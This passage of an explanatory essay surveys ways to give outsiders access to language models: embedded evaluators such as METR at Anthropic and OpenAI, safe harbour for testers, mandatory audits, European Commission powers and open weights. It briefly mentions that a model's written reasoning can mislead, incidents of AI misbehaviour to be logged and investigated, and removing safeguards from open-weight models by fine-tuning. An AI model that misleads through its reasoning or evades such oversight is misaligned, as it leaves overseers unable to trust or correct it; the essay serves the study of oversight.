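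Written reasoning can mislead people in a similar way to a post-hoc explanation, even though the model produces it before the answer and can use it to reach the answer.

### Who would get to look inside

Proposals for opening up language models differ in what they reveal and to whom:

| Proposal | What it opens | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Internal tools, records and conversations with staff, with exceptions | Evaluators the company has chosen |
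| Legal protection for testers | No new information, but testers can send risky queries without fear of being sued | Any researcher acting in good faith |
| Mandatory audits | Depends on the access that auditors get | Auditors |
| The European Commission's powers | Documents, the model and its source code | The Commission and experts it appoints |
| Open weights | The weights, but not necessarily the data or training code | Anyone |

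Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, the evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

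Six METR employees have desks, company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that they can't see customer data, confidential exchanges with lawyers or, in general, the design of the models. Anthropic fears the design could leak because the evaluators may also work for its competitors. The company can't veto their reports and can remove information only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can publicly object if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much. These are much better terms than the researchers had at OpenAI in the summer.

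UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, with METR alone on the highest. Evaluators on the middle level see less but can publish without permission. Those on the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. This resembles the graduated disclosure Cofone proposed for insurers, except that Anthropic decides who gets which level.

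OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI described the arrangement as a first phase, so access may still expand.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

Embedded evaluators can work only where a company invites them. Wijk and colleagues report that they took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They also write that METR depends on good relations with companies, and that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators. These concerns affected their judgment calls about drafting and redactions, although they stand by their conclusions.

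Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But evaluators also depend on the company for access, and one who publishes a damaging report may not be invited back.

There may also be too few evaluators. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people will have trouble just keeping up with the documents. The Hugging Face investigation supports his objection, since three people could not read the records of a single incident.

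Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or their findings have little effect on the company's decisions. According to The Decoder, METR has also proposed that companies log incidents of AI misbehaviour and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. A shared log would make it harder for a company to invite investigators only when the findings are likely to be favourable.

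### Protecting testers and requiring audits

Researchers outside these arrangements can still test a hosted model through an ordinary account. But to find out whether it will help with a crime, they have to ask it to, which usually violates the company's terms of use. The company could then close their accounts or sue them. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to do either to people who test models in good faith and report flaws responsibly.

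This promise would require little of companies and would protect critics they would never invite inside. Criminals could pretend to be testers, so the promise would need conditions, such as requiring testers not to publish a dangerous flaw before the company has had time to fix it. Testers would still be limited to queries, so they could discover that a model gives dangerous answers but not why.

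Illinois's law SB 315 will require audits of frontier developers starting in 2028, so a company there won't be able to avoid scrutiny by declining to invite auditors. How much the audits reveal will depend on the access auditors get. If auditors can only query the finished model, they will miss anything like the July incident, which mostly involved a model that OpenAI never released.

The European Commission already has wider powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. For an evaluation, it can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and it can fine companies that refuse. The Commission has to protect trade secrets, so the public doesn't see the same material. This makes its powers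 more useful for correcting a dangerous model than for letting outsiders discuss one.

Companies object that every additional person with access makes theft more likely. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tests on the company's computers without being able to copy the weights, or having them work in a secure room on site, much as nuclear inspectors have long done. They also argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. These arguments answer the objection well for a few vetted auditors, but not for proposals to release the weights to everyone.

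### What open weights reveal

Some developers let anyone download their models' weights. A researcher can then keep a copy that never changes, which solves the problem Chen and his colleagues found with GPT-4. She can also use every white-box method and publish the results without asking for permission.

People who want to misuse the model have the same freedom. They can fine-tune away its safeguards in private, and the developer can't monitor them or take the weights back. Releasing weights only on request, as with AlphaFold 3, reduces this danger but lets the company choose who tests its model.

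A developer that releases a model's weights can still withhold the training data and code. Five of the 13 companies in the transparency index had released the weights of their flagship models, but IBM was the only one to release code that let others both train and run its model. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, scored 30 on average, below the overall mean.

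Publishing the weights also doesn't make them easier to understand. Interpretability methods can identify some patterns in them, but Casper and colleagues describe thorough analysis of large models as an unsolved problem.

A fixed copy could still help someone contesting a decision. If a benefits office had used an open-weight model and recorded the version, settings and instructions, an applicant's expert could rerun her case with the misread letter corrected. The expert could then show whether the mistake had changed the result, even if they could not explain how the model reached it.
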